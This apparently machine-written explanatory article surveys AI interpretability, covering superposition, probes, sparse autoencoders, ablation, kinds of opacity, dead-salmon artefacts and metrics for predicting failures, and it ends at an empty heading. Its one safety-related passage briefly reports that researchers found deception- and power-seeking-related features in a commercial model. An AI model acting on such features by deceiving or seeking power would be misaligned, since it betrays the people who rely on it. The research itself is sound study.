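# Partial interpretability of learned models and the predictability of their failures

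## How a learned model comes to behave as it does, and what can be seen inside it

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data. People write the procedure that trains it, but nobody writes down the rules it follows when it labels an X-ray or answers a question. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find those rules afterwards by studying what happens inside the model. So far, they can read only some of what a large model computes, for some inputs and with some error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

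The gap matters because models fail, sometimes in ways their developers did not expect. Someone who knew every rule a model follows could in principle predict where it would fail. Researchers know only a few of the rules, and it is much less clear which failures they can predict from those.

### Written rules and trained weights

In the early 1970s researchers built MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood. People wrote its rules by hand, and MYCIN could list the rules that contributed to each diagnosis. A doctor who disagreed could look for the rule at fault, and a programmer could change it.

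A modern system for reading chest X-rays has no such list. Its developers choose the data, say 100,000 X-rays that radiologists have marked as showing pneumonia or not. They choose the architecture, which is the layout of the calculations that turn an image into an answer. They also choose the objective, a formula (usually called the loss) that measures how far the model's answers are from the radiologists'. An automatic procedure then produces the model from these choices.

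The calculations take place in a neural network, which consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a **weight**, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.3, the inputs 0.5 and 0.2 give an output of 0.5. The inputs 0.1 and 0.4 give a total of −0.5, so the output is 0. Many recent networks use a smoother function, but the principle is the same. The weights, here 2 and −1, stay fixed once training is over. The outputs change with the inputs, and researchers call them **activations**.

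Training starts from random weights. The network labels a batch of X-rays, and the procedure calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is a small step size. If the slope ∂L/∂w is 0.4 and the step size is 0.1, a weight of 2 becomes 1.96. The procedure repeats this update many thousands of times, for millions or billions of weights. No person writes or checks a rule about lungs at any point. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) that people understand the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, but not why it produces the behaviour they see.

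Neurons are arranged in **layers**, and each layer processes the output of the one before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model in which the first layers detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

Most language models have a design called the transformer, which adds **attention heads** to the layers of neurons. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of activations for each token. An attention head moves information between these lists. For each token, it assigns weights that sum to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, and copies over a blend of their information in those proportions. One well-known type, the induction head, helps a model continue repeated text. If "Marie Curie" has appeared once and "Marie" appears again, the head gives most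 of the weight to the token that followed the first "Marie", and the model predicts "Curie".

Developers usually train large models in stages. Pre-training, on billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad base. **Fine-tuning** then continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. It adjusts the same weights that pre-training set, so a change made for one purpose can also affect other behaviour.

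### Familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and failures

An input is **in-distribution** if it resembles the training data, and **out-of-distribution** if it differs in a way that matters. For a model trained on X-rays of adults from one hospital, an X-ray of an adult taken there next week is in-distribution, but an X-ray of a small child is out-of-distribution. Every new image differs somehow from the training images, so only differences that affect the answer count, and it is often hard to tell beforehand which those are. Training corrects the model only on the training examples, and several different rules can fit those examples equally well.

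A **failure** is an output or action that is wrong or unwanted by a standard set before anyone judges the model. If a hospital has agreed that later laboratory tests settle who had pneumonia, a case of pneumonia that the model misses is a failure. Without such a standard, people could call any surprising output a failure, or excuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems.

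A **failure mode** is a kind of situation in which a model fails much more often than elsewhere. Suppose the X-ray model misreads 2 percent of all images but 30 percent of those taken with the patient lying down. Each misread image is a single failure, while the failure mode is the whole category of images of patients lying down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents a failure mode in language models, whose performance tends to decline in languages that are rare in the training data. Averages can hide a failure mode. If 1 percent of the test images show patients lying down, misreading them adds only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a developer who looks only at that rate will probably miss the problem. A developer who knows about the failure mode can test for it or send those images to a radiologist.

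### Features and superposition

The tools for looking inside a model mostly work on activations. A list of 4,000 activations is hard to read as it stands, so researchers treat it as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions and look for directions that mean something. A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as such a direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In the simplest picture, the activations are a weighted sum:

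h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is now the direction of one feature (above, it was a weight of the network), and each f is the strength of that feature in the current input. The hypothesis that networks work this way has a good deal of support, but it has exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

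A space of 4,000 dimensions can contain at most 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more features than that. **Superposition** is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks and found that they could do this, provided they were not purely linear.

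Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and a single activation. If a mention of a dog adds 1 to the activation and French text subtracts 1, a value of 1 means a dog, −1 means French, and 0 means neither. But the activation is also 0 when both are present, so the readout is wrong in that case. If each feature occurs independently in 1 percent of texts, they occur together in only one text in 10,000, so the code works well nearly all the time. Three features fit into two dimensions similarly, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Any one of them can be read when it occurs alone, but all three at equal strength cancel out and look the same as none.

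Researchers call this cross-talk "interference". In these toy cases, it causes errors on unusual combinations of features, which a test set drawn from ordinary data is least likely to contain.

Superposition became the leading explanation for why single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The explanation is now in dispute. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata describes the audits behind this estimate as preliminary and says that it shifts with the threshold for what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis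 for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron they describe is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". They found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

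If these results hold up, the parts of a network are easier to name than most researchers believed two years ago. Explaining how hundreds of thousands of these parts act together on one input is a separate problem.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and ablation

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read one property off a model's activations. Researchers run the model on inputs for which they already know the property, record the activations at one layer, and fit a simple formula that predicts the property from those activations, all without changing the model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 example in which Bürger and colleagues recorded activations while language models processed true and false statements. Using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, their classifier told unambiguous truths from falsehoods in a test set with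 94 percent accuracy.

That is good evidence that the activations contain something closely tied to truth, at least for statements of this sort. It does not show that the model uses this information when it answers. The activations of an X-ray model, for example, might reveal which hospital took the image even if the hospital has no effect on the diagnosis. Conversely, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that such a probe cannot recover. For the code for dogs and French text, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout captures only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are, while a simple nonlinear one captures about 99 percent when each feature occurs in 1 percent of texts.

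A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , with every fᵢ ≥ 0

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activations. The second penalises every feature in use, which pushes most of the f's to zero. Afterwards, people or other models name a feature by examining the texts on which it is most active.

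In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and together these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One feature was active on both written references to the Golden Gate Bridge and images of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The team also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. The dictionary is incomplete, so the model may have features that are missing from it.

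To learn whether part of a network affects its behaviour, researchers have to interfere with that part. **Ablation** means disabling or overwriting one part to see what changes. In the simplest version, researchers set a neuron's activation to zero and run the same input again. If the answer changes, the neuron contributed to the original answer.

Researchers also ablate many neurons at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested a model that sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. They kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks and set the rest to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within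 the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which leaves far more to interpret in the larger model.

Like a low overall error rate, a small rise in average loss is weak evidence about rare inputs, because a large change on one input in a thousand hardly moves the average. Ablating a single part can also mislead when other parts perform the same function. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a neuron whose removal has no visible effect may still contribute. When ablation does have an effect, it shows that the part matters but not what the part computes.

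### What a partial view would have to deliver

Shi and colleagues separate six claims that researchers make about features, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The activations carry the feature | Some readout predicts it better than a guess made without the activations |
| People can read the feature | A stated kind of readout recovers its value within a stated error |
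| People have found its direction | A method recovers the direction itself from samples of activations |
| A reconstruction can replace the activations | Swapping it in preserves the model's behaviour |
| The feature affects behaviour | Changing it changes the output by the claimed route |
| The explanation captures the mechanism | It correctly predicts the results of changes that it was not fitted to |

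A good probe shows that people can read a feature, and a well-designed ablation can show that the feature affects behaviour. Predicting a new failure comes closest to supporting the claim in the last row, because the explanation has to hold for a case it wasn't built from.

In 2021 Elhage's group wrote that people routinely discovered unknown capabilities in large models years after training, and hoped that reverse-engineering the models might help to anticipate safety problems. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, still treats that passage as a statement of the field's purpose. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the past year has moved towards work with nearer-term safety uses, including anticipating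 how training will shape a model's alignment. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that ordinary tests detect failures but cannot explain their causes, and that even partial insights can rule out some hypotheses. They also point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models. Even researchers with full access have not settled how much a partial understanding of a model helps them predict failures that nobody has yet seen.

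## What it means for a model to be partly interpretable

A model is **partly interpretable** when people can correctly explain some of its parts, some of its behaviour, or an approximation of it, but not the whole model. **Opacity** is a person's lack of knowledge about why a system does what it does. There are several kinds of opacity, and a model can be opaque in one sense but not in another.

### Kinds of opacity and transparency

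In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys proposed a widely used definition of opacity. He called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to judging what it produces. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who deal with them. Opacity in Humphreys's sense depends on both the system and the person, so the same X-ray model can be more opaque to a radiologist than to the engineer who built it.

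A correct explanation of a model may also become wrong when the model is updated. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters the same facts about two similar patients, one before a software update and one after it, and gets different diagnoses. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot tell how or why an update has changed a system.

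Under Humphreys's strict definition, a single unknown element makes a process opaque. This puts a network that nobody has examined in the same class as one that researchers partly understand, so later writers have split the concept up.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. It is **simulatable** if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is **decomposable** if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It has **algorithmic transparency** if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will arrive at a single best solution.

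Simple models can fail these tests too. Lipton argues that a very deep decision tree or a linear formula with very many inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The table applies the three senses to several models, assuming enough varied training data.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula with five named inputs, such as age and temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
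| Linear formula with 100,000 named inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear formula with five unlabelled inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network with two hidden neurons | Yes | Often | No |
| Large neural network | No | For some parts | No |

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats these senses as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The third and fourth rows suggest otherwise. Anyone can multiply five unlabelled numbers by five weights without knowing what the numbers stand for. The small network could be the example that Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, use to introduce neural networks, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One set of weights that does this is:

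y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A reader can check all four possible inputs in a minute. But training that starts from random weights can get stuck before it finds a solution like this one.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what people know about a program. **Functional transparency** is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and data. Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. For example, programmers of a climate model may have added so many local fixes over the years that nobody can state its overall algorithm. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope,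 and even perfect knowledge of the algorithm and code would not reveal the error.

Creel notes that a person who had the weights of a small neural network could trace its response to an image neuron by neuron and still lack functional transparency.

For learned models, philosophers also distinguish between opacity in training and opacity in use. **Training-opacity** means that experts cannot tell, by inspection, how the training data produced a model's weights. **Inference-opacity** means that they cannot tell why the model generally gives a certain output for a certain input. A simple spam filter can be inference-opaque without being training-opaque. It stores how often each word appears in spam and in other mail, and it combines these frequencies into a score. Anyone can check a stored frequency by counting, even if the filter covers a million words. But its verdict on a long message may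 depend on thousands of small frequencies, more than anyone can keep in mind.

A similar pair of terms applies to science done with neural networks. **How-opacity** is ignorance of how a network adjusts itself to data, and **what-opacity** is ignorance of what it has learned from the data. Physicists who use a network to look for new particles don't need the history of each weight, but they want to know which patterns the network learned. A hospital likewise needs to find out whether its X-ray model learned to recognise pneumonia or the make of the scanner, regardless of how training produced that result.

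Some of this ignorance may be permanent. Boge and Grünke argue that one kind of opacity is fundamental, but that other kinds are contingent and researchers in high-energy physics can partly overcome them. In computer simulations the contingent opacity comes from complexity, and in deep learning it comes from the method itself, so the remedies differ.

### Four ways of being partial

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to measure the ground between full knowledge and none. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model, which people use to answer questions about it. The quality of the explanation is its average error:

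L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

Here, e is the explanation, and D measures how far apart the two answers are. The questions might be "What will the model answer for this image?" or "What will it answer if we set this neuron to zero?" If an explanation gives the right answer to 80 of 100 such questions, and each wrong answer counts as 1, the average error is 0.2.

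A model is transparent to a person, for a given set of questions, if the person has a usable explanation that answers all of them correctly. It is opaque if no explanation the person has does better than guessing. It is partly interpretable if it falls between these two cases. Any such judgment has to specify the set of questions, because an explanation that predicts the model's answers for ordinary images well may be useless for predicting the effect of changing a neuron.

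An explanation can fall short of the whole model in four main ways. One is that it covers only some **components**. For example, researchers know how induction heads continue repeated text, but most other parts of the same models remain unexplained. Understanding a component helps predict a failure only if that component is involved in the failure.

An understanding of a model may cover only some inputs. A team might work out exactly how a model handles one question without knowing how it handles the next. Creel warns against treating knowledge of one traced path as knowledge of the whole program, because the easiest path to trace may be one that leads straight to an error message.

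An explanation can also be correct at a coarser level of description. "The model reports pneumonia when one lung looks much cloudier than the other" might be true even if nobody knows which neurons make the comparison. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, goes further and argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people can always examine its design, purpose, inputs and outcomes. Kroll gives the example of a lending model that judges borrowers by their clothes. Reviewers should reject it without studying the mechanism, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. This advice is sound once reviewers know that the model relies on clothes, but that may be hard to discover if the model works from photographs of the applicants.

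Finally, an explanation may be an **approximation**. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations, and the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of their variance unexplained. LIME, which Creel discusses, approximates behaviour instead. It fits a simple linear formula to a classifier's predictions near one case, such as a patient's diagnosis. Its explanations are partial in two ways, because they apply only near that case and are only approximately right there.

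### Grey-box and hybrid models

Engineers also speak of grey-box models, but they mean something else. A **grey-box model** combines a structure taken from theory with numbers estimated from data. To predict the temperature T inside a building, an engineer might start from the physics of heat loss:

C · dT/dt = (T_outside − T) / R + P

In a grey-box model of a heated building, an engineer uses temperature records to estimate the building's capacity to store heat and its insulation. Both quantities have a meaning before anyone looks at the data, but the weights of a neural network do not. "Grey" describes how the engineer built the model, whereas "partly interpretable" describes what people know about it. Grey-box testing, in which testers use partial knowledge of a system's internal workings to choose their tests, is different from both.

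A **hybrid model** sends some cases to rules that people can read and the rest to a network. Suppose a hospital's system decides 70 percent of cases by written rules, with an error rate of 1 percent, and passes the harder 30 percent to a network that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, the rules produce 7 errors and the network 30. About four fifths of the errors therefore come from the unreadable part of the system, even though people can read how it decides most cases.

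The hospital at least knows where the readable part ends, because it decided which cases go to the network. Researchers who explain part of an ordinary network usually have no such boundary, so they may not be able to tell whether their explanation covers a new input.

### Measuring how complete an explanation is

One way to measure completeness is to put the explanation in the place of what it explains and see how much worse the model gets. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run. They compare the rise in loss with the rise they get from setting the same activations to zero:

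share of loss recovered = 1 − (L_reconstruction − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

If replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, and replacing them with zeros raises it to 10, the share of loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/8, or 97.5 percent. Even a mediocre reconstruction scores high on this measure, because zeroing a whole layer ruins a language model.

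The **compute-equivalent loss**, a harsher measure, is how much less compute developers would have needed to train a model that performs only as well as this one does with the reconstruction inside it. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, going from 2.2 to 2.0 takes more than six times the compute. The reconstruction that recovered 97.5 percent of the loss therefore loses the benefit of more than 80 percent of the training compute. At the same rate, the 2.9 percent rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues saw when they set most neurons to zero is equivalent to losing roughly 40 percent of the training compute. Actual rates vary between models, but small changes in loss can correspond to considerable differences in ability.

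Other measures count the parts that people can explain. Anthropic (2023) held that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The autumn 2026 results from Cammarata and from Shone and Dunlap are far more favourable to the neuron as a unit. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. When Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay's overall view a working hypothesis.

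Outside researchers disagree about how much this changes. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an *MIT Technology Review* report, describes two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the top models.

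Hilton's figure does not necessarily conflict with Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, because people can name a neuron's function without knowing how the model uses it. Naming every neuron's function also becomes harder when a computation involves many neurons. If people can name the functions of 90 percent of neurons, and the rest are scattered at random, they can name all the functions in a 20-neuron computation only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). inneratom-ai found that large models need far more than 20 neurons per token.

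Researchers who trace computations one prompt at a time can also report the share of prompts for which they found a satisfying explanation. This share is closer to what a user wants to know, but it depends on which prompts the researchers tried and how strictly they judged the explanations. It will probably be higher for short, familiar prompts than for the requests a model receives in use.

### Must a simple explanation be wrong?

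In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on some inputs, because an explanation that always agreed could replace the model. People may not know which inputs those are. Rudin concluded that important decisions call for models that people can read from the start.

As a general rule this is too strong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny model with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

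A = X,  B = X,  Y = A or B

Because the model contains a redundant part, "the output equals the input" is simpler than this description and correct for every input. Rudin could reply that people should then use the short description instead of the model. They should in this case, but nobody has a short description that matches a large language model on every input.

The short description fails when a researcher changes the model's internals. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output is 1 and no longer equals the input. So an explanation can describe a model's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when someone intervenes inside it.

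Rudin's argument also concerns explanations that stand in for a whole model. An account of one induction head doesn't cover the other heads, so it can be much simpler than the model without being wrong. Understanding even one part of a model can be valuable. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. They did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only this association could foresee the danger of using the model to decide who gets treated first, since patients with asthma would then get less treatment.

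The argument holds for approximations of a whole model, and it matters a great deal for predicting failures. Suppose the rule about the cloudier lung agrees with the X-ray model on 97 percent of images, and the model misreads 2 percent. The 3 percent where they disagree could include every image that the model misreads. In that case, someone who used the rule to forecast the model's answers would be right 97 percent of the time but miss every failure. Researchers therefore have to check which images the rule and the model disagree on.

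Rudin's alternative also has a limit. As Lipton's point about size implies, a model built from readable rules stops being readable as a whole when it has too many.

### Partial explanations and false ones

A partial explanation leaves things out but need not include anything untrue. People can easily go from a partial explanation to a false one, as the model with two copies of its input shows. The statement that A is enough to produce the output is true but partial. The claim that the model works through A alone is false, yet a standard test seems to confirm it, because the output still equals the input every time when researchers disable B. Disabling A gives the same result, so the test equally supports the claim that the model works through B alone.

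Setting A to 1 while the input is 0, an interchange intervention that gives A the value it would have on a different input, does separate the candidate explanations. The output becomes 1, whereas someone who thought the model worked through B alone would have expected 0. That person would also not foresee that a fault leaving A stuck at 1 makes the output wrong whenever the input is 0. The right experiment is obvious in this example, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that in a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will tell rival explanations apart.

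Some explanations are false because there was nothing of the relevant kind to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. In interpretability, a **dead-salmon artefact** is an explanation that a method produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Researchers usually look for one by applying the method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

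*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with probes on BERT, an older language model from Google. The probes had to tell from BERT's activations whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. At every layer they did much better than guessing. The experiment then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and compared the scores:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (number of random copies + 1)

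If 9 of the 100 copies had matched the trained model, p would be 10/101, or about 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test could not distinguish trained BERT from its random copies at any layer. Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, and words like "awful" and "wonderful" often indicate a review's sentiment. A probe can use that information to predict sentiment even though the network has learned nothing about it.

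Some findings hold up under this test. In another experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. The model's representations of single words, before any further processing, accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. With the later layers randomised, the figure fell to about 38 percent by the last layer. The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones by that point, so they had learned something about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

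Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. As a control, the team fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

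In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks mostly remained tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues allow that the autoencoders may be describing the random networks faithfully, since a random network still preserves some of the structure of its input. "This feature responds to the word *river*" can therefore be a true description of a random network, but a high score is not evidence that the model learned the concept of a river or will use it on a new input.

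The features that researchers find also depend on the texts they give the autoencoder. When Goodfire trained autoencoders on Llama-3-8B, it tried several combinations of datasets and found that a collection of chatbot conversations gave the most effective features for chat applications. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanations of single neurons changed with the dataset. testingthewaters argues more generally that the dataset determines how hard a model is to interpret.

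Which features a dictionary leaves out therefore depends on the data used to train it, and this matters most for unfamiliar inputs. If researchers train an autoencoder only on X-rays of adults, nothing in its training would lead it to learn a feature for the growth plates in children's bones. When they find no such feature in the dictionary, they cannot tell whether the model does not respond to growth plates or whether the autoencoder missed the feature because its training data included no children.

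## What it means to predict a failure, and whether explanations help

A hospital that wonders whether its X-ray model will fail on children may want to know how often the model will fail, on what kinds of image, or whether its answer for one particular child is wrong. Someone can know one of these things without knowing the others. It also matters when the hospital needs to know, because more evidence becomes available as developers train, test and use a model.

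### Kinds and times of prediction

The broadest prediction is an **overall rate**, the share of a stated set of inputs on which the model will fail. Boge and Grünke give the usual technical term, generalisation error, for the error to expect on a new input. A narrower prediction is that the model will show a particular **kind of failure** that nobody has yet observed in it. The narrowest prediction is that a **single answer** is wrong.

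| | Before training | After training, before testing | While the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | "Smaller versions suggest that it will misread about 2 percent of images." | "Models with similar weights misread about 2 percent." | "It will make more errors this month, because we have a new scanner." |
| Kind of failure | "It will do badly on children, because the training data include none." | "It relies on a hospital's tag, so it will fail on images from elsewhere." | "It will keep failing on images from the new scanner." |
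| Single answer | Seldom possible | "It will misread this image, which has a misleading tag." | "This answer is probably wrong, so a radiologist should check it." |

Early predictions give developers more options. If they know before training that the model will do badly on children, they can collect images of children. A prediction made while the model is running comes too late for that, but a radiologist can still check the answer before anyone treats the patient. Some researchers try to predict failures at this later stage from the model's activations.

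Correctly predicting a model's overall error rate reveals very little about which answers will be wrong. If a developer knows only that the model will misread exactly 20 of 1,000 images, there are still more than 10⁴¹ sets of 20 images that it could misread. A prediction also has to be specific to be useful. "The model may struggle with unusual images" is not much use to a hospital, because almost no result could prove it wrong.

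### Scoring predictions of single failures

Suppose a predictor scores each of ten X-rays for how likely the model is to misread it, and the model then misreads two of them. A radiologist checks the images from the highest score to the lowest. **Precision** is the share of the images checked so far that the model misread. **Recall** is the share of the misread images that the radiologist has found so far.

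| Image | Score | Model's answer | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Right | 0/1 | 0/2 |
| B | 0.8 | Wrong | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.7 | Right | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| D | 0.6 | Wrong | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| E | 0.5 | Right | 2/5 | 2/2 |
| F | 0.4 | Right | 2/6 | 2/2 |
| G | 0.3 | Right | 2/7 | 2/2 |
| H | 0.2 | Right | 2/8 | 2/2 |
| I | 0.1 | Right | 2/9 | 2/2 |
| J | 0.0 | Right | 2/10 | 2/2 |

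**AUC-ROC** is the probability that the predictor ranks a random failure above a random success. There are two failures and eight successes, which makes 16 pairs. Image B ranks above seven of the successes and image D above six:

AUC-ROC = (7 + 6) / 16 ≈ 0.81

The AUC-ROC is the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which shows how many failures a predictor catches for a given share of false alarms. A predictor that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

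**PR-AUC** summarises how precise the predictor remains as the radiologist looks for more of the failures. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each point where the radiologist finds a new failure:

PR-AUC = (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.5

The baseline is the failure rate, here 0.2.

When failures are rare, the two measures diverge, and a predictor with a respectable AUC-ROC can produce many false alarms. Suppose there are 100 images like each of the eight successes, with the same scores, but still only two failures. The AUC-ROC remains 0.81 because each failure still ranks above the same share of successes. But the radiologist now has to check 101 images to find the first failure and 202 to find both, and the PR-AUC falls to about 0.01, against a baseline of about 0.0025.

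Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. If the hospital reads the scores in the table as probabilities, they add up to 4.5 expected failures, more than twice the actual number. Someone who gives every image a 20 percent chance of failure gets the overall rate exactly right but has an AUC-ROC of only 0.5, since ties count as half.

### Explaining and predicting come apart

The ability to explain a system and the ability to predict it can each exist without the other, as four simpler systems show.

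SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a string of 256 bits. Its designers published every step, yet nobody knows how to predict a new file's string without carrying out the steps. Changing one letter of the file typically changes about half the bits. People can still predict that the string will have 256 bits, and that about half of a large collection of files will produce strings beginning with 0.

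A double pendulum is a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end. Physicists have known its equations for centuries, but when it swings widely, a small error in measuring its starting position grows roughly exponentially:

error after t seconds ≈ starting error · e^(λt)

If the error grows tenfold every second, a starting error of a millionth of a degree becomes a whole degree after six seconds. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely delays this by only three seconds. But anyone can predict that friction will eventually leave the pendulum hanging still.

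A developer can use a scaling curve to predict a model's loss without an explanation of what the model has learned. Suppose a developer trains three language models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and their losses are 3.0, 2.67 and 2.38. Each loss is about 11 percent below the previous one, so the developer predicts a loss of about 2.1 for the next model, again with ten times the compute. The developer can't tell from this which questions the next model will get wrong.

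A short decision list permits both. A hospital might sort X-rays by these rules:

1. If the patient is under 16, send the image to a radiologist.
2. Otherwise, if the patient's blood oxygen is below 92 percent, mark the image as urgent.
3. Otherwise, mark it as routine.

A nurse can explain every decision and predict it in seconds. The nurse can also foresee that an adult with a collapsed lung but normal blood oxygen will wrongly get "routine". Foreseeing this failure takes some medical knowledge as well as knowledge of the rules, because the nurse has to know that "routine" is the wrong answer.

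People know every arithmetic step in a large neural network, as with the hash function, and can often forecast its average performance, as with the scaling curve. Developers can run the network to see what it does with a particular input, so a prediction is useful when running it would be dangerous, there are too many inputs to try, or nobody has the input yet.

### The argument from superior capability

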